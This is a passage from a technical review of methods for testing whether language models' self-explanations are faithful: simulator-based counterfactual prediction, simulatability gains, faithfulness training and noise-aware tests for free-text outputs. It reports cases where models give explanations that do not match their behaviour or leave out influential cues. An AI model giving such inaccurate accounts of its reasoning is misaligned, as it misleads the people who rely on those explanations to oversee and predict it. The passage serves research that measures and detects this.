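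Some of the known answers are themselves uncertain. To check that the false information had taken effect, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the false information there concerned famous capital cities. CC-SHAP's two best results, 89.8% for explanations written after the answer and 93.9% for reasoning written before it, both come from the analogy task, so they are poor evidence that the method works.

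Zaman and Srivastava recommend that future work use graded versions of the insertion test, such as Siegel and colleagues', but their own comparison doesn't include one. To test one fairly, researchers would have to let each altered model write its own explanations after many insertions, because a correlation can't be computed from a single prepared sentence.

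## Asking an observer to predict the answer to a changed question

The tests in the previous section mostly check whether an explanation contains a particular word or concept. But an explanation also implies answers to questions it doesn't mention. To test these implications, researchers show an observer the explanation and a changed question, and ask the observer to predict the model's answer. The observer, called a simulator, can be a person or another model. Most of these tests use questions with short or fixed answers, though researchers have since extended them to summaries, medical advice and behaviour in real conversations.

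### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In one, the models answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which take several steps of factual reasoning. In the other, they judged which of two replies to a post people had preferred.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that the explanation might settle, ten for each StrategyQA question and six for each pair of replies.
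3. Three people judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together entail an answer to each new question. If they entail none, the testers drop the new question.
4. The explained model answers the remaining questions, and the testers compare its answers with the entailed ones.

In the earlier example about eagles, the explanation that all birds can fly implies that the model will answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", so a "no" counts as a failed prediction. The "no" would be correct, but it would show that the model doesn't apply the rule in its explanation. The explanation implies nothing about whether penguins can swim, so the testers would drop that question. On StrategyQA, they dropped about 41% of the questions.

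Precision is the share of correct predictions among the questions that remain:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C\* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the simulator's prediction for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If the testers keep six of ten questions about birds and the model answers five of them as predicted, precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

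Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C\*

Here α is a measure of similarity between two questions. Chen and colleagues tried three measures. The simplest ignores common words such as "can" and divides the number of words the questions share by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. If every pair in the set had this similarity, generality would be 0.67. This version measures how much the wording varies rather than how much the subject does, so "Can penguins fly?" and "Do sparrows get airborne?" have a similarity of zero, although they test the same claim.

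A tester needs to score both generality and precision because the two were almost uncorrelated. An explanation that applies to many questions is no more likely to predict the answers correctly.

Step 3 includes the entailment rule because people disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, the model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only if one followed from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill gaps, so "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use them because pigs are known to be omnivores.

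Filling the gaps this way can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. If the model doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it can answer "no" to the question about pigs and chopsticks while following its explanation exactly, and its answer will still count as an error. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's background beliefs for every question would take too long.

### How well the precision score works

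On StrategyQA, the precision of GPT-4's explanations was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 77.3% and 76.8%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

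To check that precision can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the other answer. Precision was 38.2% for the forced explanations and 83.4% for the normal ones, so it can detect an explanation that contradicts the model's answer. But such an explanation is an extreme case, and the check doesn't show whether precision would also detect one that merely left out an important factor.

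The annotators agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on the preference task. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (0.486 and 0.296), so Chen and colleagues used it as the simulator for the preference task and kept human simulators for StrategyQA. Explanations on the preference task had higher precision, between 85.2% and 93.0%, but these figures are less certain because the annotators often disagreed about what the explanations entailed.

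Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. For each question, they compared four explanations from two models, each of which explained in two ways. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for predicting the models' behaviour.

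The result is good evidence against a strong link, but a weaker link could have gone undetected. Each explanation's precision is estimated from about six questions. If the true precision is 80%, an estimate from six questions has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, enough to hide a modest correlation. Chen and colleagues cite the higher correlation between different people's plausibility ratings (0.388) to rule out noise, but that figure reflects only the noise in those ratings.

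### Subtracting what the simulator could predict anyway

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Without reading any explanation, someone who knows about birds could predict that a capable model will answer "no" for penguins, and an explanation claiming that all birds can fly would make that prediction worse. More often, the explanation, the model and the simulator are all right about the facts, so the prediction succeeds whether or not the explanation describes how the model works. Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy without explanations, so we can't tell how much of their figures of around 80% is due to the explanations and how much to the simulator's own knowledge.

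The usual remedy is to have the simulator make each prediction twice. The first time, it receives the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. The second time, it also receives the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

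An explanation that raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a quarter of the simulator's errors, so its normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. One that raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 also adds five percentage points but removes only an eighth of the errors, so its normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

These are the results for three of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested:

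| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |

When observers saw the explanations, they predicted the first two models' answers with almost equal accuracy. Gemma's answers were harder to predict without explanations, so its explanations improved accuracy more.

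Normalising magnifies small changes when the baseline is high. A fall in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.97 is one more wrong prediction in a hundred, but it gives a normalised gain of −0.5. Normalising also doesn't remove the influence of the simulator. Averaged over the explained models, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations tested with the same simulators.

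### Neighbouring cases from real data

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The researchers turned each row into a short description and asked the model a question about it. For example, they described a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and asked whether he had heart disease. The changed question came from another row of the same table that differed in at most two features. Five models acted as simulators.

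They chose neighbouring rows because they see three problems with invented edits:

- Many tests change one word or concept at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine.
- Edits can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method of editing concepts to a table of breast cancer patients, it changed a woman's age from her sixties to her thirties but left the statement that she had gone through menopause at or after 40.
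- A question that is too far from the original tests general knowledge instead of the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

Real neighbours have disadvantages too. If two features differ and the answer changes, the pair doesn't show which feature was responsible. A test for discrimination may have no pair that differs only in gender. The method also needs a table with many similar rows. Even here, two of the seven datasets are artificial. The staff-turnover table is synthetic, and a program generated the dilemmas about self-driving cars.

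The choice of neighbours also affects the score. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five features to differ, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B was lower than when they allowed only one or three. An explanation that describes the model well near the original case may be of little use for cases further away.

### What the gains show about self-explanation

Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gains were 11% to 37%. They rose steadily with model size within the Qwen 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models.

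The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so simulators predicted its choices better when they hadn't read its explanations. Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social bias, similar to the one about the bake sale, with a language model making the edits. The gains on these questions were 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the roughly 35% that both models averaged on the main datasets.

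Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predict the wrong answer after reading it. For the ten models whose rates they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

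That example is clearly inconsistent, but the overall rate probably overstates how often explanations mislead. The definition doesn't require any of the simulators to have been right without the explanation, so it also includes pairs that were hard to predict. Randomness in the explained model also adds errors. Each model answered each question only once, and even a simulator that always predicted the most likely answer of Qwen 3 32B would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness can explain only part of the shortfall from 100%.

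Any sensible explanation might produce a positive gain, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Normalised gains were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations than with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

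The advantage is consistent across all five families, but it is small. It was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations. Models with no access to the explained model's reasoning therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The gain is useful to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but it is weak evidence that an explanation reports what happened inside a particular model.

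Part of the benefit seems to come from correcting the simulators' habit of predicting changes that don't happen. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17.2% to 38.8% of the time. With explanations, these rates fell to between 11.8% and 20.4%. A useful control would give the simulators a fixed sentence, such as a reminder that small differences often don't change the answer. If that reduced the errors as much, we would learn little about the explanations from this part of the gain.

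### How the type of question affects the gain

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations the same and varied how they produced the changed questions. They started from StrategyQA and used seven methods. For three of these, language models wrote related questions freely, as in Chen and colleagues' test. The other four made a specific kind of change:

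- replacing a key term with a related one
- changing a quantifier, for example from "all" to "some"
- adding a relevant fact to the question
- contradicting an assumption in the question, for example by supposing that France has a president instead of a king

The simulators were a weaker and a stronger language model. The average gain was about 0.30 for the weaker model and 0.15 for the stronger one, which predicted more answers correctly without help. No method of changing the questions gave the largest gain in every setting. Replacing a key term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker simulator, and changing a quantifier was among the best and most consistent methods for the stronger one.

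Some baselines are surprisingly low. Before reading the explanation, the weaker simulator was right on only 40.5% of questions with an added fact, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hong and Roth separately report how often the simulators made a guess and how often their guesses were right, so the low figure probably counts declined guesses as errors. If so, some of the gain may come from explanations making the simulator more willing to guess.

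Hong and Roth also found that simulators often repeated the model's original answer. Explanations reduced this most when the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question. In those cases, repetition of GPT-4's original answers fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 15 points at most for the four specific kinds of change. Mayne and colleagues observed the opposite error, with simulators predicting too many changes. The error an explanation corrects therefore depends on the simulators and the questions.

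The gains were much smaller for people. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions of each type, and explanations raised their overall accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so the explanations mostly made them more certain. In one type of failure, a participant changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

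The language-model simulator matched the participants' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so its larger gains are poor evidence that an explanation would help a person.

### Comparing attributions with written reasons

Researchers can also use a simulator to compare different kinds of explanation, provided they are all in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a second study by Hong and Roth, used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and some questions had no answer in it. The study tested explanations of three small open models, with GPT-5-mini as the simulator.

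Hong and Roth first computed attributions for the model's answer and turned them into sentences. One template, for example, states that the model mainly relies on a certain sentence and then quotes it. They compared these with reasons that the models wrote themselves. The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
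|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Quotation of the top-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked sentence and top-ranked word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-ranked word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama 3, quoting a random sentence from the passage gave a gain of 4.5 points, so the attribution method found more useful sentences than random selection did. But the advantage depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from the top-ranked sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9.

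A simpler possibility is that some of these explanations may have helped by quoting facts from the passage that the simulator needed to answer the second question. The printed prompts for the simulator contain both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. In one example, GPT-5-mini first guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. The explained model's reasoning included the fact that no such office appears in the passage, and with that reasoning GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This could also explain the poor results for single words and fluent rewriting, which leave out most of the passage.

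A further experiment supports this interpretation. When Hong and Roth used Llama's step-by-step reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to the other models. They likewise conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

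The advantage of reasoning before the answer does not hold in every study. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasons written before and after the answer, and in Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study, reasons written afterwards did slightly better. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations for users led to better predictions than their raw reasoning. The raw reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with about 35 in the SQuAD study, which may have made useful information harder to find.

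### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a model acting as simulator may largely ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. They studied text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a biography. In the fullest version of the test, the simulator first receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts from the same dataset. The new texts are not edited versions of the first 20, but a simulator could also answer the question itself when given edited texts.

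Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Yet simulators that received only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), probably because the same texts misled both models.

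The simulators gave the correct sentiment for almost every IMDB film review, whatever explanations they received. They agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, so they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly telling them to reproduce that output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

Across all datasets, explanations based on concepts usually added only one to three points for three of the four simulators, and tended to make predictions worse for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier of biographies, one method described the concept most relevant to "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label. The average score on that set of professions was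 71.2% with either method.

Subtracting a no-explanation baseline removes the accuracy the simulator gets from solving the task unaided, but the gain still depends on how the simulator uses the explanation. If the simulator ignores explanations, good and bad explanations will both have gains near zero. If an explanation contains facts that help the simulator solve the task, it will produce a gain even if those facts played no part in the explained model's decision.

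An earlier version of this test tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulator had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing the hidden names. They added a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". With the names hidden, it beat every real method and scored 13.8 points higher on average than no explanation. With the names visible, the difference from no explanation was only 0.2 points.

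Poché and colleagues recommend several changes to tests that use models as simulators:

- Include more cases where the explained model is wrong, because general knowledge of the task is less help in predicting errors.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report the results for each.
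- Repeat the test with enough random samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so more capable models might make better use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues' larger gains may also reflect harder questions. Qwen 3 8B, for example, answered only 62.3% of questions correctly on average across their six tables, so knowing the correct answer would have been of limited help in predicting its answers. A simulator could still do well by assuming that another language model would answer the way it would, which is one reason predictions made without explanations were already around 70% accurate.

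### Training a model to be predictable

A simulator's success can also serve as a reward in training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's written reasoning when a simulator could use it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. When the simulator predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its reasoning, and they trained it on the rewrites that led to correct predictions. For their general questions, they kept only cases where the simulator and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by solving the task.

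In one version, the original question contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed question left it out. The score combined how often the simulator detected that a cue had changed the answer with how often it detected that a cue had made no difference. Training raised this score by about 35 points. The trained models could still follow the cues, but their reasoning was more likely to mention this. With general questions about related subjects, training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. The two gains use different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

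On two of the four datasets with general questions, the simulator improved even when it received only the model's original answer, without its reasoning. The model's answers had become more consistent, which made them easier to predict without making its reasoning more informative. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so a model trained to report the influence of planted cues was not easier to predict on general questions. The improvement on cues also depended on the type of cue. For Qwen 3 235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% when a cue favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when it counted against one.

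## Why the test is harder when the output is free text

Free text makes each of the four steps of a counterfactual test harder. Suppose a language model summarises a newspaper article about a council meeting. In the article, the council votes 7–4 to close Mill Lane library, residents object, and the council approves £2 million for road repairs. The model writes, "The council voted 7–4 to close Mill Lane library, despite objections from residents." When a user asks why it chose the library vote, it explains that it picked the most disputed decision.

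### Predicting a summary

To test this explanation, a tester could edit the article so that residents object to the road repairs and the library closes without opposition. The explanation then implies that the new summary will be about the roads, but it doesn't imply any particular wording. Even a tester who knew the model's most likely summary would rarely predict the exact text. If that summary has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the model will write it in only about 1.5% of runs (0.9⁴⁰).

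Chen and colleagues left generation tasks to future work for this reason. They imagine a model whose explanation for its summaries is that named entities, such as people and places, are important. To predict the model's summary of a new document, a person who believed this explanation would write one full of names. The model's summary might also be full of names, but the two would probably differ, so the prediction would seem wrong even though the explanation was right.

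Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also left tasks such as translation and question answering for future work. Their method needs a foil, an alternative output to contrast with the one the model gave, and a summary has no obvious equivalent of a classifier's second-ranked label. If the model wrote "close", its second choice might have been "shut", which means the same thing.

A more workable approach is to treat an explanation as ruling some outputs out. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of an explanation that a summary should include the key event. If the new document is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can't predict the wording but can rule out summaries that omit the ceremony. The prediction is now a set of outputs, h(x′), and it succeeds if the model's actual output,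 M(x′), belongs to the set:

precision = the average of 1[M(x′) ∈ h(x′)] over the simulatable inputs x′

Vague predictions score well under this formula alone, because a set containing every possible text can never be wrong. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore count an input as simulatable only if the set is much smaller than the set of all possible outputs. But this is very easy to satisfy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ strings of 40 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so even the prediction "the output will be a summary of the article" excludes almost all of them.

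The tester needs a prediction that would often fail if the explanation were false. Here are three predictions for the edited article:

| Prediction | Summaries that would meet it |
|---|---|
| The summary mentions a council decision | Nearly all, whether or not the explanation is true |
| The summary is mainly about the road repairs | Many if the explanation is true, fewer if it is false |
| The summary reads "The council approved £2 million for road repairs, despite objections from residents" | Almost none, even if the explanation is true |

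Only the prediction about the road repairs is useful, and the tester had to decide what counts as "mainly about". Limpijankit and colleagues can't list every output in the set either, so in practice they check whether separate pieces of information, called atomic units, appear in the output.

Chen and colleagues suggest showing a simulator the model's real summary among several fakes and asking which is real. With three fakes, guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The difficulty depends on the fakes. If they are all about the library, the explanation helps the simulator choose the summary about the roads. If they are also about the roads, even a faithful explanation doesn't help, and if they are about a football match, the simulator can pick the real summary without the explanation. The simulator might also recognise the model's style, so the tester still has to subtract the simulator's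 accuracy without the explanation.

### Editing the article

Suppose the tester makes a simpler edit, so that the council votes 7–4 to keep the library open. The model now writes that the library will stay open, as any competent summary would. This shows that the model reports votes correctly, but gives no evidence that it chose the library because the decision was disputed.

This problem is severe in summarisation because summaries repeat facts from the source, so changing any repeated fact will usually change the summary, regardless of why the model included it. Mayne and colleagues object to edits that mainly test general knowledge, and note that a test's validity depends on which counterfactual inputs it uses.

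Sometimes the tester wants to measure competence. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, asked models for advice on heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, a British health body. They changed details that should alter the advice, such as a patient's cholesterol, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. A reliable model changes its advice only in response to the first kind. But this doesn't test an explanation, because a model could respond correctly to cholesterol and still misreport why it gave its advice.

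To test an explanation, the tester should choose edits after which more than one output would be acceptable. For example, the model might have written about the library because that decision was the most disputed, or only because it came first in the article. The tester could move the paragraph about road repairs to the top without changing any words. A summary about either decision would still be good. If the model prefers the most disputed decision, it should still write about the library, and if it prefers whatever comes first, it should switch to the roads.

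Long inputs also make it hard to change one thing at a time. To remove the dispute over the library, the tester has to change the vote, delete the residents' objections and perhaps rewrite the headline. The library then takes up less of the article, which could itself make the output switch to the roads. A second edit that replaces the objections with an equally long description of the building would help show whether the dispute or the length of the coverage caused the switch.

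### Measuring the noise floor

Because the model samples its tokens at random, its summaries vary even when the input stays the same. Before attributing a difference to an edit, a tester has to know the noise floor, which is how much the outputs differ across repeated runs of the unedited input.

To measure the noise floor, the tester has the model summarize the original article several times and scores the similarity of every pair of summaries. Suppose three runs give pairs with similarities of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 means identical. The average is 0.87, so the noise floor, or the average difference without any edit, is 0.13. If summaries of the edited article have an average similarity of 0.85 to the original summaries, the difference is 0.15, only 0.02 above the noise floor. Three runs are far too few to show whether the edit caused that extra 0.02.

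The tester has to measure the noise floor separately for each input and each sampler setting. For example, summaries of an article about a single decision would probably vary less than summaries of an article about two decisions of similar importance.

Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but like counting label flips in a classifier, it would hide how much the probabilities changed. An edit that lowers the probability of "library" from 0.51 to 0.49 could change the subject of every summary, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would have no visible effect.

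### Comparing distributions of outputs

Rauba and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether a difference exceeds the noise floor:

1. Run the original and edited inputs k times each.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector that is meant to represent its meaning. Measure the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original replies, then the similarities between original and edited replies. Measure how much the two collections differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when their distributions are the same.
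4. Shuffle all 2k replies into two random groups and calculate the divergence again. Repeat this B times and count the shuffles, n, that give a divergence at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is (n + 1) / (B + 1), calculated as in the comparison of a rationale with random words. The shuffling is valid because, if the edit has no effect, independent replies to the two inputs are interchangeable. It needs no new runs of the model, which are usually the main expense. A tester who tries many edits should use a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level, on average, one in 20 edits with no effect will seem to have one.

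The test also assumes that the embedding model represents meaning well. If it gives "voted to close the library" and "voted to keep the library open" nearly the same vector, the test may miss the most important change in the summary. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a negative result as no detectable change in meaning under the chosen similarity measure. They also found that changes were harder to detect with longer prompts, which is a problem when testing summaries of long articles.

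In one experiment, models were given a role to play before answering a healthcare question. None of the four medical roles had a detectable effect on GPT-4's answers, and neither did the roles of a child or a robot from the future. The test did detect an effect for a comedian, with a divergence of 0.32, and for a reviewer for a machine-learning conference. The medical roles still had divergences between 0.20 and 0.25, so the divergence has a noise floor, and its raw value can't be read as the size of an effect.

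The test can also miss a large change in what the model writes about. Suppose half the summaries of the original article are about the library and half are about the roads, and after an edit all of them are about the library. Summaries on the same subject have a similarity of 0.9, and those on different subjects have a similarity of 0.6. With many runs, the pairs compare as follows:

| Pairs of summaries | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.6 |
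|---|---|---|
| Both from the original article | 50% | 50% |
| One from each article | 50% | 50% |
| Both from the edited article | 100% | 0% |

The test compares only the top two rows, which are identical, so it would find no effect. Including the pairs from the edited article would fix this.

A low p-value shows that the replies changed, but not that they changed as the explanation implied. To check whether they did, the tester could use a behaviour rate, such as how many summaries of each article are mainly about the roads.

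### Reusing the same random noise

A tester can use the same noise in both runs instead of measuring it. One sampling method makes this straightforward. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

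Suppose the model has to choose between "close" and "shut", and the random numbers are 0.30 for "close" and 0.50 for "shut". Here is what it writes for the original article and after two possible edits:

| Article | Probabilities of "close" and "shut" | Total for "close" | Total for "shut" | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | close |
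| Edit A | 0.70, 0.30 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | close |
| Edit B | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.69 + 0.30 = −0.39 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | shut |

Two runs on the original article would choose different words 48% of the time with fresh random numbers, but they always choose the same word when they share the same numbers, so the noise floor is zero. The sampler also has counterfactual stability, which means it can switch to another token only if the edit has made that token more likely relative to the one it first chose. Edit A makes "shut" relatively less likely, so the sampler must keep "close".

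In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built this sampler into two small open models. They record the state of the random-number generator at each step so they can change a word partway through a text and reuse the original random numbers for the rest. Restarting with the same seed would not work, because the numbers would no longer match the same positions in the text.

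In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island but loses the love of her crew and family. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. When it sampled with fresh random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When it reused the original numbers, the next sentence stayed the same, but the captain then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily.

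This shows that the name affected the text on that run, but not that "Maeve" generally leads to happier endings. With other random numbers, the same change might turn a happy ending into a sad one. A claim about the usual effect of a name therefore needs many pairs of stories.

Comparing each output with its own counterfactual can reveal effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, but most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men.

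If nobody recorded the noise, a tester can infer it from the finished text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw random numbers for each step that would have made the model pick the token in the text. Many sets of numbers would do this, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual texts. They used it to study changes to the model, but it also works for changes to the input.

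Both methods depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. A different sampler could draw tokens with the same probabilities but respond differently to an edit. For example, it could lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token at a random point. If an edit makes the first token more likely, the other tokens shift along the line. The same point may then fall on a different token, even if the edit changed neither the old token's probability nor the new one's.

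Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that works if the sampler adds independent random numbers from a single distribution to the tokens' scores. But a commercial model may not sample that way. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by controlling the sampler, which users of closed models usually can't do. They note that two common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens can break counterfactual stability. They also note that researchers dispute whether stability is always desirable. The test by Rauba and colleagues needs only the replies and an embedding model.

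Shared noise also helps less once the two summaries no longer line up word for word. If the edited article leads the model to add one word near the start of its summary, every later random number applies to a different point in the text. The rest of the summary may then vary almost as much as it would with fresh noise.

### Deciding what counts as a change

A classifier's label either flips or it doesn't, but a summary can change in several ways at once. These are possible replacements for "The council voted 7–4 to close Mill Lane library, despite objections from residents":

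| New summary | Main change |
|---|---|
| Councillors decided by seven votes to four to shut Mill Lane library, although residents objected. | Wording |
| The council approved £2 million for road repairs. | Content |
| The council voted to close Mill Lane library. | Length |
| The council ignored residents and voted 7–4 to close Mill Lane library. | Stance |

The summary with a new stance keeps ten of the original 13 words, while the reworded one keeps only five. The rewording would therefore count as the larger change under a score based on shared words, although its meaning is almost the same. These categories also overlap, since the shorter summary has lost content. Which change matters depends on the explanation being tested. For example, looking at stance would be the best way to test a claim that the model tries to sound neutral. Length would not be relevant to a claim about how the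 model picks its subject.

A small change in the probabilities can also cause a large change in the text, because each token affects all the later ones. If the summary begins "Residents" instead of "The council", the rest of the sentence has to be different. Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, intending to change only the location. The original model had written that the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. With the same sampling noise, the altered model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

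Some differences between outputs may have no cause that an explanation could usefully describe. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character's name changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. They don't expect anyone to predict such differences from what people currently know about a model, and they filter them out of their evaluation.

### Attributions for many output tokens

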